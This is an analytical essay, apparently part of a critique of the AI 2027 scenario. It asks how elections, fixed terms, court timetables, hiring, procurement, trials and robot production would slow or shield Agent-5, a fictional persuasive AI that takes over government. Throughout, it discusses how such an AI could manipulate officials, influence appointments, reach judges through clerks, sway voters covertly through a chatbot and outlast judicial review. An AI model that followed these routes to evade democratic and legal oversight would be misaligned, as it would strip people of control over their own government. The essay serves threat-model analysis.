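In 2012, the EPA skipped public comment to help a company, which is what OpenBrain might want an agency to do. The truck maker Navistar was running out of the credits that let it sell engines that did not meet a pollution limit, so the EPA issued an interim rule letting it keep selling them if it paid a penalty. Competitors sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the only emergency it addressed was Navistar's own financial trouble. The court suggested that a threat to national security might have been different. Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons would therefore be a much better argument for skipping comments than OpenBrain's profits, and judges may find it hard to question secret military evidence.

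An agency that loses in court can usually start again and take comments properly, but the shortcut then makes the delay longer. The agency may also be able to fix the problem before it loses. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld final rules on contraceptive coverage that agencies had first issued as interim rules, because the agencies had asked for comments before making them final. The Court did not decide whether the agencies had good cause to issue the interim rules. OIRA's October 2025 memo nevertheless treats the decision as a full endorsement of putting rules into effect first and dealing with comments later.

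A lawsuit over a rule can last months or years, and the rule usually stays in force during that time unless a judge suspends it. If a court struck down the driverless-truck rule after eight months, the trucks would have to stop, but the factories would already have received eight months of parts.

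## Election dates and fixed terms of office

An agency can skip a comment period and risk a court challenge, but no official in Washington has the power to skip a presidential election. People who want an officeholder to act differently can try to persuade that person at any time. Voters who want a replacement have to wait for the next election, and then for the winner's term to begin.

### What Congress could change and what it could not

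Acts of Congress, not the Constitution, set the date of federal elections (Curran, 2024, *Election Day*). In 1845 Congress chose the Tuesday after the first Monday in November for picking presidential electors, the people who formally elect the President. It moved House elections to the same day in 1872 and Senate elections in 1914. The next presidential election therefore falls on November 7, 2028. The Constitution does fix the length of each term and the day it ends.

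| Rule | Where it comes from | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Election day in November | Acts of Congress | Congress, with the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto |
| Terms of two years (House), four (President) and six (Senate) | Constitution | Two thirds of each chamber and three quarters of the states |
| Terms end on January 3 (Congress) and January 20 (President) | Constitution | Two thirds of each chamber and three quarters of the states |
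| Popular vote for presidential electors | State law | Each state's legislature, before election day |
| Dates of presidential primaries | State law and party rules | States and parties, and some governors in an emergency |

The President cannot change any of these rules alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Postponing Federal Elections and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) counts more than 100 statutes that give him special powers in a national emergency, none of which lets him postpone or cancel an election. No war or pandemic has changed the date of a presidential election.

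So even if Agent-5 convinced the President that Chinese weapons made it too dangerous to vote, the election would go ahead. Agent-5 could try to convince Congress as well, but a new date would help it little. National Geographic points out that Congress can move an election earlier but has much less room to delay it, because terms end in January whether or not anyone has voted. An earlier election would not remove anyone sooner either, since the winners would still have to wait until January to take office.

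Even if a President managed to prevent the 2028 election, his term would still end at noon on January 20, 2029. The House would have no members after January 3, so there would be no Speaker to succeed him. With no new President or Vice President either, the Senate's president pro tempore, usually the longest-serving senator of the majority party, would act as President. Of the 66 senators whose terms run past January 20, 40 caucus with the Democrats, so a Democrat would replace a Republican President unless governors changed that balance by filling the empty seats.

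States have somewhat more freedom. The law professor Morley argues that federal law lets them postpone or extend a federal election when a serious emergency stops them from holding it on election day, and that courts can sometimes do the same. For presidential elections, the statute that Curran quotes limits this to "extraordinary and catastrophic" events and to procedures the state enacted before election day. To delay a national vote this way, an AI would have to win over many states one by one, and the delay could still last only until January.

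### Sixty senators by persuasion or by election

Voters elect about a third of the Senate every two years. If Agent-5 had won the trust of every elected official in Washington by the end of December 2027, and voters wanted all of those officials out, they could replace only about a third of the senators at the next regular election, in November 2028.

| Officials in office in December 2027 | Next regular election | Successors take office |
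|---|---|---|
| President | November 2028 | January 20, 2029 |
| All 435 members of the House | November 2028 | January 3, 2029 |
| 34 senators | November 2028 | January 3, 2029 |
| 33 senators | November 2030 | January 3, 2031 |
| 33 senators | November 2032 | January 3, 2033 |

Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes. Voters would need at least two elections to fill 60 seats with new people, whereas persuading 60 sitting senators requires none. If challengers won every Senate race in 2028, they would hold 34 seats, short of a majority, and 60 new senators could not vote together before January 2031.

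Real elections replace far fewer people than that. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) called this a result that even the most hopeful Democrat could not have foreseen after 2024. They gained nine Senate seats, their best result since 1958, yet only 19 of the 100 seats got a different senator. At that pace it would take four elections, spread over six years, to replace 60.

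The Democrats had 47 senators before the election, counting two independents who sit with them, and will have 56 in January 2027, along with at least 260 House members. They will still need four more Senate votes to end a filibuster. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 30 House Republicans. Even after a landslide this large, the new majority cannot restrain AI companies by statute unless it persuades some of its opponents.

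A party that wins control of the government also has to agree internally. Mesa notes that in 2021 the Democrats held the White House and both chambers, yet President Biden's main domestic bill, Build Back Better, collapsed in a fight within the party. Replacing an officeholder changes who has to be persuaded, but persuasion still takes time.

Some officials can be replaced between elections. The President can dismiss a cabinet secretary on any day. When JD Vance and Marco Rubio left the Senate for the executive branch in January 2025, the governors of Ohio and Florida appointed successors, and voters had no say until November 2026. An AI facing one stubborn senator could look for a job she would rather have, then advise the governor on whom to appoint. Congress can also remove a President by impeachment, which takes a majority of the House and two thirds of the Senate. All of these routes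 depend on consent, so a superhuman persuader could use them. House seats, however, can be filled only by election.

### Early elections and amendments that need two votes

In Britain the Prime Minister can ask for an election at almost any time. Rishi Sunak announced one on May 22, 2024, and people voted 43 days later. A 2011 statute tried to fix the length of each parliament, but in October 2019 Parliament got around it within three days by passing a short act for a December election. During the Second World War, Parliament extended its own life year by year, so the House of Commons elected in 1935 sat until 1945. A persuaded majority can lengthen a term set by ordinary law, but the US Congress cannot lengthen its own terms this way.

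Early elections could let voters step in sooner, but the government usually chooses the date. A Prime Minister advised by Agent-5 would avoid October 2027, when the leaked memo has caused an uproar, and might well choose the weeks around Christmas, when the public mood is cheerful. Members of parliament could try to force an earlier election through a vote of no confidence, unless Agent-5 had already won over most of them.

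Sweden has a stronger safeguard for its constitution. Parliament must approve the same amendment twice, with a general election between the two votes. Suppose Agent-5 persuaded all 349 members to approve an amendment giving an AI permanent control of the country's economic zones. Their unanimous vote would have no legal effect until voters had elected a new parliament and it had approved the same text. The current members could not waive this rule, because removing it would itself require an amendment passed in the same way.

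Swedish governments can shorten the wait by calling an extra election, which must be held within three months. The constitution normally requires nine months between the introduction of an amendment and the election, but a parliamentary committee can waive that period if five sixths of its members agree. A wholly persuaded parliament might therefore finish in months instead of waiting up to four years for a regular election, but it could not skip the election. If the voters were persuaded too, or simply re-elected the same people, the rule would only have delayed the amendment.

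The American Constitution is harder to amend in normal times, because 38 states must ratify a change after Congress proposes it. When the legislatures ratify, the change must pass in at least 75 chambers. But no election has to take place between proposal and ratification. The states ratified the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18 about 100 days after Congress proposed it in 1971. Most of the usual delay therefore comes from disagreement, whereas the Swedish rule imposes a delay by law. The Twenty-seventh Amendment does resemble the Swedish rule, because it lets a change in the pay of Congress take effect only after the next House election.

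Agent-5 might never need a constitutional amendment in any country, since even the Swedish parliament can pass an ordinary law or a budget without waiting for an election.

### No federal general election before the forecast date

The Congress that voters chose in November 2026 first meets in January 2027, and the next federal general election comes 22 months later. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive advance in AI between those dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They use the term for, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

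Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. They calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up about five months ahead of the scenario. They also extend several trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and get dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. All of these dates fall before the presidential election.

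If the forecast is right, voters have already chosen almost everyone who will hold federal elected office when this AI arrives. Voters could still warn politicians in 2027 through special elections for empty House seats and through regular elections in the few states that vote in odd-numbered years, but neither is likely to change who controls Congress.

The forecast may be wrong, and it has changed a lot recently. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Under his model, the speed-up the group now estimates for November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. If the AI arrived a year or so later than forecast, Americans would be choosing a President and a House at about the same time. Companies and officials would have to make their most important decisions during a campaign, or in the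 74 days between the election and the inauguration, when a defeated party could still hold the White House.

### The 2028 election in the two endings

The race ending of *AI 2027* does not mention the 2028 election. This is strange because the public in the story dislikes AI for most of 2027. In July, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. In October, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and many legislators say that stopping it is their top priority. If the election were held that month, the President might well lose.

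The election comes 13 months after the uproar of October 2027, and by then the mood has changed. The 2027 holiday season is a time of "incredible optimism", and by mid-2028 people are happy to be replaced at work because Agent-5 handles the transition so well. The election would then probably favor whoever was in power, which is believable because voters often reward a booming economy. It might even help Agent-5 by removing politicians who had refused to use it. The least convincing part is how fast opinion turns, from uproar in October to contentment by the end of December, before Agent-5 is available to the public.

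The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* depicts the 2028 presidential election. In March the Vice President is trailing badly and campaigns on having kept OpenBrain from building dangerous superintelligence. OpenBrain's new AI, Safer-3, could be the best campaign adviser in the world, so the Oversight Committee gives both major parties equal access to it, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle otherwise. Over the summer the government makes peace with China and releases more information about its AI program. The Vice President is five points ahead by September and wins easily in November.

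The election is still unfair, even though both candidates have equal access to the same speechwriter. In May the government released a smaller version of the next model, Safer-4, to the public, with instructions to improve how people feel about AI. A footnote adds that nobody told the public about them. Millions of voters are therefore talking to a chatbot that is secretly defending the incumbent's most controversial policy. The effect might be small, since Velez and colleagues found that covert argument by a current chatbot hardly moved opinion, but Safer-4 is far more capable.

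During the campaign, the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be "much too slow", and most voters accept this. He is partly right, but neither Congress nor the committee can vote on each decision about a system that thinks 40 times as fast as a person. The committee consists of ten to twenty executives and officials, who must approve every change to the AI's guiding rules. Congress could write those rules in advance, choose the committee's members, or demand to see its records. In an emergency, Congress can pass a law within days if its members agree, so the delay would come mainly from disagreement about who should control the AI, a question the opposition candidate wants debated in public.

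### Protection for whoever is in office

Fixed terms slow down anyone who has to replace officials, and in the autumn of 2027 that can include Agent-5. A senator who won in 2026 and refuses to talk to Agent-5 keeps her seat until January 2033, and Agent-5 cannot bring her next election forward. She can keep issuing warnings and voting no for years after her colleagues have given in. Because senators' terms end in different years, AI-friendly candidates cannot replace every senator like her in a single election.

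The same six-year term also protects a senator who does whatever Agent-5 recommends. Voters cannot recall a member of Congress, and two thirds of the senators serving in December 2027 are not up for election until November 2030 or later. In the race ending, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030, before those senators face another election.

Elections can influence officials before anyone votes. House members who want to keep their seats have to think about November 2028 throughout 2027, which gives angry voters some power over them during the uproar about Agent-4. But officials worried about re-election will also want the best campaign advice available, and by December 2027 the most powerful members of Congress can get it from Agent-5.

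For most of the race ending, fixed terms help Agent-5 more than its opponents, because it gets what it wants by persuading whoever is in office, and fixed terms keep those people there. Its opponents are less persuasive, so they need elections more than it does, but the first one comes 11 months after humans have probably lost control. If the same AI arrived in the summer of 2028, people could vote within months, before it had become everyone's adviser, and it would have to win over a new President in January.

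## Court schedules and whom the delay protects

Voters have to wait until the November 2028 election, but someone harmed by a government decision can sue as soon as it takes effect. A court could therefore intervene in the autumn of 2027. How much a lawsuit would achieve depends on how long each stage takes and on what the government can do in the meantime.

### From filing to final ruling

Suppose the President creates an economic zone whose factories may ignore limits on water pollution, and a farmer downstream sues in a federal trial court. She first has to show *standing*, meaning that the zone harms her in particular, or soon will, and that a court order would help. Polluted fields would probably be enough. Judges might turn away the people most worried about Agent-5, because general alarm about AI does not give them standing. People also cannot sue over a decision they have not heard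 about.

The farmer can ask for a temporary order straight away. A *temporary restraining order* can come within hours and lasts up to two weeks unless the judge extends it. A *preliminary injunction* can last until the judge decides the case. To get one, she has to show that she will probably win and that waiting would cause harm nobody could repair later. Whoever loses can appeal and ask the higher court for a *stay*, which pauses the ruling during the appeal. The last step is the Supreme Court, which turns down most cases. The Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026).

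The median civil case in the federal trial courts, including those settled or dropped, took 6.9 months in the year to June 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The median had been 22.5 months the year before, when judges closed an unusually large number of cases, many of them probably old. Cases that went to trial took 33.7 months, and 66.4 months in Washington, D.C. But only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, or 0.4%, went to trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. Judges usually decide challenges to federal actions from written records, so the farmer would probably not have to wait for a trial.

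An appeal takes another 9.9 months. For appealed cases, the median time from the first filing to the end of the appeal is 33.9 months.

### Where an appeal's ten months go

U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* divides appeals into stages. The figures are national medians for the year to September 2025.

| Stage of an appeal | Median months | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the appeal to the last main brief | 6.0 | Lawyers' work, and parties who prefer to wait |
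| Last main brief to argument, or to judges taking up the case without one | 4.4 | The queue |
| Argument to decision | 3.2 | Judges' work and disagreements |
| Decision without argument, once judges take up the case | 0.3 | Judges' work |

About three quarters of these appeals ended without oral argument, which is why the stages of an argued appeal add up to roughly 13.6 months, more than the 9.9 months. Adding medians gives only an approximate total.

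AI could shorten the briefing most easily. Court rules set deadlines for briefs but let a party file early, and Agent-5 could write a brief in minutes. If both sides finished their briefs within a week, an argued appeal would take about eight months. But a party that benefits from delay would use all the time the court allowed. Faster drafting has not visibly shortened appeals so far. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals*, the median time stayed between 9.7 and 9.9 months in every year from 2021 to 2026, while chatbots became widely available to lawyers.

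The queue is harder to shorten because Congress sets the number of judges. There are 677 federal trial judgeships, the same as in 2021. Filings in those courts rose by 19% in the year to June 2026. The cause is unclear from the statistics, but AI that makes lawsuits cheaper could add more filings. Judges can still move an urgent case to the front, as the director of the permit office could with an application.

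AI could also help write opinions, if judges allow it. But judges spend some of the 3.2 months trying to persuade one another, and Agent-5 cannot take part in those discussions.

### Why Agent-5 cannot take a judge aside

In AI 2027, the most powerful officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day. Federal judges may not talk to it this way about a case before them, because their code of conduct bars private communication about the case with one side or with outsiders, apart from narrow exceptions such as scheduling. A judge who wants written advice from an outside legal expert must tell both sides first and let them respond.

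The rules therefore do not allow the bargains and regular advice that could win over a senator. Agent-5 would have to argue in public against an opponent who responds. Federal appeals courts also generally limit a main brief to 13,000 words, which might reduce the advantage AI gained over human debaters by writing more.

The protection has gaps. Judges may discuss cases privately with their law clerks. If a clerk asked Agent-5 to summarize the briefs, Agent-5 would get the private access that the code denies to a lobbyist, and the losing side might never know. Both sides' lawyers might also be relying on Agent-5.

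An AI could also advise the President on whom to appoint, but federal judges normally serve for life, so an AI that wanted different judges would have to wait for the present ones to leave. On average, about 22 of the 677 trial judgeships were vacant in the year to June 2026. The regional federal appeals courts had no vacancies, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*.

### TikTok in a month, tariffs in a year

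The Supreme Court can move much faster than these medians suggest. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless it was free of Chinese control by January 19, 2025. TikTok asked the justices for emergency help on December 16, and SCOTUSblog's *Firebaugh v. Garland* shows that they had scheduled an argument by December 18. They heard it on January 10. A week later, 32 days after the request, the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) unanimously upheld the law.

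The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok ban in a month because the ban was about to begin. Its speed had little practical effect, since courts rely on the executive branch to enforce the laws they uphold. Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts that the app went dark and soon came back. On January 20, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days.

The challenge to Trump's emergency tariffs took much longer. He announced tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China on February 1, 2025, and on imports from almost every other trading partner on April 2. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that no earlier President had used this emergency law to impose tariffs.

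Learning Resources, a toy company, sued over the tariffs on April 22. Its injury was obvious because its import costs were going to rise from $2.3 million to more than $100 million a year, according to Oyez, a website about Supreme Court cases. On May 28, in a separate case, the Court of International Trade found the tariffs unlawful and ordered the government to stop collecting them nationwide, according to *No. 24-1287 Letter* (2025), which Learning Resources sent to the Supreme Court. A trial court in Washington ruled for the company on May 29.

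Neither ruling stopped the tariffs, because judges stayed both. On June 10 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases, let collection continue until it decided the appeal, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* records. Ten days later the Supreme Court refused to speed up the company's request to skip the appeals court, according to SCOTUSblog. The Federal Circuit ruled against the tariffs on August 29. On September 3 the government asked the Supreme Court to review that decision, and the justices agreed six days later. The Supreme Court's docket, *No. 25-250*, shows they heard arguments on November 5 and ruled against the tariffs on February 20, 2026.

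| Stage of the tariff case | Days |
|---|---|
| Learning Resources sues, until both trial courts have ruled | 37 |
| Until the Federal Circuit rules | 92 |
| Until the Supreme Court takes the case | 11 |
| Until the argument | 57 |
| Until the ruling | 107 |
| Total | 304 |

The longest stage was the justices' deliberation, which lawyers could not have shortened by writing faster. Even so, the case was quick by ordinary standards, and two courts had found the tariffs unlawful in little more than a month. The tariffs remained in effect for another nine months because courts stayed those rulings.

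By March 4, 2026, Customs had collected about $166 billion in IEEPA tariffs from more than 330,000 importers, according to Thompson Hine's *CIT Suspends Earlier Order Directing IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026). Skadden's *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court’s IEEPA Ruling* (2026) reports that Customs had not yet refunded anything since the Supreme Court's ruling. By August the government had paid back more than $115 billion. Rogelberg's *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (2026) found that thousands of importers were still waiting in November, many of them small businesses that lacked the lawyers or the paperwork to claim.

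### Acting first and answering later

The President imposed the tariffs without needing a judge's permission. An executive act usually takes effect first, and a court reviews it later if someone sues, so slow courts protect whoever has already acted.

The tariff case was favorable for the challengers because a court can order the government to repay money with interest. The capture of a government would be much harder to undo. If judges ruled after a year that the military should never have given Agent-5 access to its networks, they could order the access to end, but Agent-5 would keep everything it had learned. They could close an unlawful robot factory, but by then its robots might have built several more factories.

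The government can also respond to a defeat by using a different law. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump ended the emergency tariffs and imposed a temporary 10% duty under a 1974 trade law, as Abasto's *Importers File 11.2 Million Claims in IEEPA Tariff Refund Rush* describes. The trade court ordered the government to stop collecting this duty from two businesses and the State of Washington. On June 11, 2026, the Federal Circuit stayed that order too, according to International Trade Insights' *Burlap and Barrel*. The 1974 law limits such duties to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so an appeal of ordinary length would outlast the duty.

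Slow courts instead hold the government back when it needs a judge's approval before it can act. Suppose officials advised by Agent-5 wanted to imprison the whistleblower who leaked the memo about Agent-4. They would need a conviction, and the median felony case in Washington takes 13.1 months from filing to completion. At that pace, a case filed in November 2027 would end around December 2028. A judge could approve jail before trial much sooner, but only after a hearing where the defense can object. Search warrants are an exception that would suit a persuader, because a judge can grant one within hours after hearing only the government's side.

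Agent-5 mostly gains power through advice, contracts and military decisions, and few of these need a judge's approval in advance. Court delays would therefore protect it more often than obstruct it.

### Orders that stop an act within days

A judge can stop the government before finishing a case. In 2020, Trump signed an order against TikTok that gave 45 days' notice, and courts blocked it before it took effect (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On January 20, 2025, he signed an order to deny citizenship to the US-born children of some immigrants. A judge in Seattle blocked it three days later, almost four weeks before it was due to apply.

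The Supreme Court can be faster still. On April 18, 2025, lawyers for a group of Venezuelan detainees asked it to stop the government from deporting them under a wartime law from 1798. The justices blocked the deportations before one o'clock the next morning. A court can therefore lawfully halt a federal action in less than a day if the judges are convinced that they cannot wait.

But the Supreme Court has weakened temporary orders. In *Trump v. CASA*, on June 27, 2025, it ruled that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for people who are not part of the lawsuit. Under that rule, the farmer might get an order that protected only her own fields while the zone kept operating elsewhere. The ruling left room for class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a New Hampshire judge used one to block the citizenship order again 13 days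 later. According to Fox Rothschild's *Court Orders $166 Billion in Tariff Refunds*, the trade court has held that the limit does not apply to it because it alone hears customs disputes for the whole country.

The justices also granted most of the Trump administration's requests in 2025 to pause lower courts' orders. In July, for instance, they let the Education Department dismiss nearly 1,400 employees while a lawsuit over the dismissals continued. They gave no reasons. If the plaintiffs later won, those jobs might be formally restored, but many of the employees would have found other work by then.

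Judging by these cases, a temporary order can obstruct an executive act, especially one that has yet to begin, but only for as long as higher courts allow. If critics had sued over Agent-5's new powers on November 1, 2027, and the suit had followed the timetable of the tariff case, the first rulings would have come on December 8, a few weeks before humans probably lose control. The Supreme Court would have ruled on August 31, 2028. The government could keep Agent-5's powers in place for the nine months between those rulings without winning the case. Its lawyers would only have to persuade two of three appeals judges, or five justices, that an immediate halt would endanger the country.

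That seems achievable, particularly if the evidence about Chinese weapons is secret. But it would require making written arguments to judges when many people were already suspicious of OpenBrain, which would be harder than reassuring a committee that wants to be reassured.

### AI companies in court in 2026

The government can act while an AI company waits for a ruling, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI contracts should allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*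 (2026) takes these dates from the court's opinion.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the decision by 2–1 on September 25. That was 206 days (under seven months) after Hegseth's declaration, much faster than the court's median of 10.9 months for an appeal. But the 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products had passed on September 2, so a win for Anthropic would have come more than three weeks after it.

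In August a federal judge in California had ruled for the company in a parallel case, finding that the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the two cases concerned different legal rules. The D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon go on removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company in this position has to defeat every legal basis for the government's action, because any one of them is enough to sustain it.

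People trying to slow AI down face the same problem, because companies do not need a court's permission to train a model. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The suit relies on a state law against unfair business practices and quotes the executives' own warnings about catastrophic harm.

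Standing may be the first obstacle. Someone who sues under that law generally must have lost money or property because of the practice, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused any such loss. California's Supreme Court has held that an organization can qualify by spending its resources to counter the practice, so the nonprofits may be able to rely on their own spending.

A day after the nonprofits sued, no defendant had responded and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The companies can keep training models unless a judge orders them to stop. The suit is in state court, so federal figures are only a rough guide, but if it took 33.9 months, the median for federal cases that go through an appeal, it would end in September 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers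 about two years earlier.

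## Implementation capacity: staff, purchasing, construction and trials

Even when no court stops a government decision, nothing changes until people carry it out. After the President approves an economic zone, people still have to hire inspectors, sign contracts, order equipment and run power lines to the site. Oakland's jobs program had money and few opponents, but years later construction had hardly started.

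Most of the delay after a decision comes from mental work or physical processes, and AI can speed up the mental work much more. Disagreement still matters because someone has to decide whose application or factory comes first.

### Hiring and clearing staff

Federal agencies took 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), published by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM wants to cut this to 80 days, and in August 2026 it urged agencies to use AI to speed up hiring (Robles, 2026, *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*). AI can sort applications and arrange interviews in minutes, but a new hire may still have to give notice at their old job.

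People who handle secrets also need a security clearance, which takes longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, gives the average times in 2026 for employees of defense contractors.

| Stage | Secret, in days | Top Secret, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The slowest stage of a security clearance is adjudication, in which an official reads the applicant's file and decides whether to trust them. Reading a file should not take longer than compiling it, so much of this time is probably spent in a queue. Persuasion would help only the few applicants it moved to the front of that queue. If an AI adjudicated each case in a day, a Top Secret clearance would take 118 days instead of 243.

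Automation can also create work for people. The government now runs continuous computer checks on employees who already have clearances, and the checks produce alerts that investigators have to resolve. These alerts are one reason the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter ending in June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

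But the council that oversees the vetting of federal workers estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of them can start after a quicker preliminary check, without waiting for the final decision. Someone who already has a clearance can move to another job within the Defense Department in about two days. A government willing to accept some risk can therefore staff a new program quickly, and Agent-5 could persuade officials to accept that risk.

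Agent-5 can also do much of the work itself. Its copies could replace analysts and lawyers, so slow hiring would mainly delay jobs that need a person on site, such as guarding a building or inspecting a weld.

### Purchasing and security approval

A commercial cloud service normally needs a security authorization from a program called FedRAMP before a federal agency can use it. In 2024 this took more than a year on average. By August 2025 it took about five weeks, according to the General Services Administration, which runs the program (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP (2025) reports that the program assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog and began testing a more automated review. These times exclude the work a company does before it applies.

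This example supports the scenario's defenders. Most of the year-long delay came from paperwork and a queue, and new leaders removed it within months. Persuasion could have led to the same decision, and AI could do much of the reviewing. But FedRAMP notes that the second phase of the automated pilot was delayed until November 2025 because Congress had not agreed on a budget and the government had shut down.

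The rules for purchasing changed quickly too. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing, within 180 days. They met the deadline and cut the rulebook by a quarter. But FedScoop (2026) reported that in February 2026 a senior GSA official said the agency was "not there" yet in retraining the people who use it.

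Large military purchases are much slower. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measured the time between asking companies for offers and signing a contract. This time fell overall between fiscal years 2019 and 2022, but the median for contracts worth more than $50 million rose by 70 days. Officials spend it evaluating proposals and negotiating, and Agent-5 could speed up both.

The Pentagon's largest weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The department also has a faster track, meant to take five years. But of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with technology that was not ready, which GAO identifies as a cause of delay.

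In AI 2027, both countries are "bristling with new weapons" by 2029, about a year after Agent-5 wins over the generals. That would be extraordinarily fast for bombers or submarines, but many of the scenario's weapons are small drones, which are far easier to make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) points out that production of small attack drones for the war in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and later passed two million drones per year.

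### Chatbots for three million people

The government can adopt AI much faster than it can buy weapons. In August 2025 the GSA and OpenAI agreed to let federal agencies use ChatGPT for a year for $1 per agency, and within a week Anthropic offered Claude at the same price. In September the Department of Health and Human Services gave all its employees access to ChatGPT.

The Defense Department moved even faster. On December 9, 2025, it launched GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By February 2026, the department reported 1.1 million users.

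Nobody had to build anything for these users, because the models ran in existing datacenters. The users needed only a contract, a security approval and a memo from leadership. This counts heavily against the objection, because Agent-5 gains influence in late 2027 mainly by giving advice.

However, a chatbot gains no authority when staff get access to it. Connecting an AI to weapons or classified networks takes further approvals and technical work. Removing a system can also be slow once staff depend on it. The Pentagon set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, about three times as long as GenAI.mil took to reach a million users.

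### Why a faster FDA would still leave years of trials

Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in *AI 2027* that even at record speed, the FDA would still be "excruciatingly slow" in mid-2028.

Most of the time it takes to test and approve a new drug passes before the FDA receives an application. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that new drugs took an average of about eight years from the first human test to approval. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug within about a year of the application, or eight months for a priority drug. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise some companies a review in one or two months. Even if Agent-5 persuaded the FDA to approve every application on the day it arrived, about seven of the eight years would remain.

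Clinical trials are slow mainly because researchers have to find enough patients and then wait to see what happens to them. A persuasive AI could recruit volunteers faster. AI labor could pick better drugs to test, so that fewer trials fail, and prepare the next trial before the current one ends. But a trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years must follow them for five years. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as whether a tumor shrinks.

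The COVID vaccines show how fast trials can go when nearly everyone wants them to succeed. Pfizer and BioNTech began testing vaccine candidates in people in April 2020 and received emergency authorization in December, less than eight months later. Their main trial gave volunteers two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the participants. Those two waits add up to about 80 days. The FDA could have accepted a shorter follow-up, but it would have known less about side effects.

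A persuaded regulator can waive a test but still lacks the information the test would have provided. A superintelligence might predict some of the results from biology alone, but it is unclear how many. AI 2027 evidently does not forecast that it would replace trials by 2028. Slow trials would do little to restrain Agent-5 anyway, because its power does not depend on selling medicines.

### A million robots a month

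Robots matter much more to the plot, because Agent-5 needs them before it can do without people. In the slowdown ending, robot design proceeds at superhuman speed, but "the bottleneck is physical" because workers have to assemble equipment and trucks have to deliver it.

*AI 2027* bases its calculation on the roughly one million cars the United States builds each month. If OpenBrain bought 10% of the car factories and converted them, it might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain starts doing this in February 2028 and is projected to make a million a month by the middle of the year. In the race ending, the zones reach a million a month by the end of 2028. That total includes humanoids, driverless vehicles and machines for assembly lines.

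The arithmetic behind the first step is reasonable. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while car factories make about 0.1 vehicles. A converted car plant could therefore make nearly as many robots as it once made cars. At that rate, making a million humanoids a month would require more floor space than all the country's car factories have.

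Making even 100,000 humanoid robots a month would be a huge increase, since the world made about 16,000 in all of 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Bank of America expects companies to ship 1.2 million in 2030, an average of 100,000 a month.

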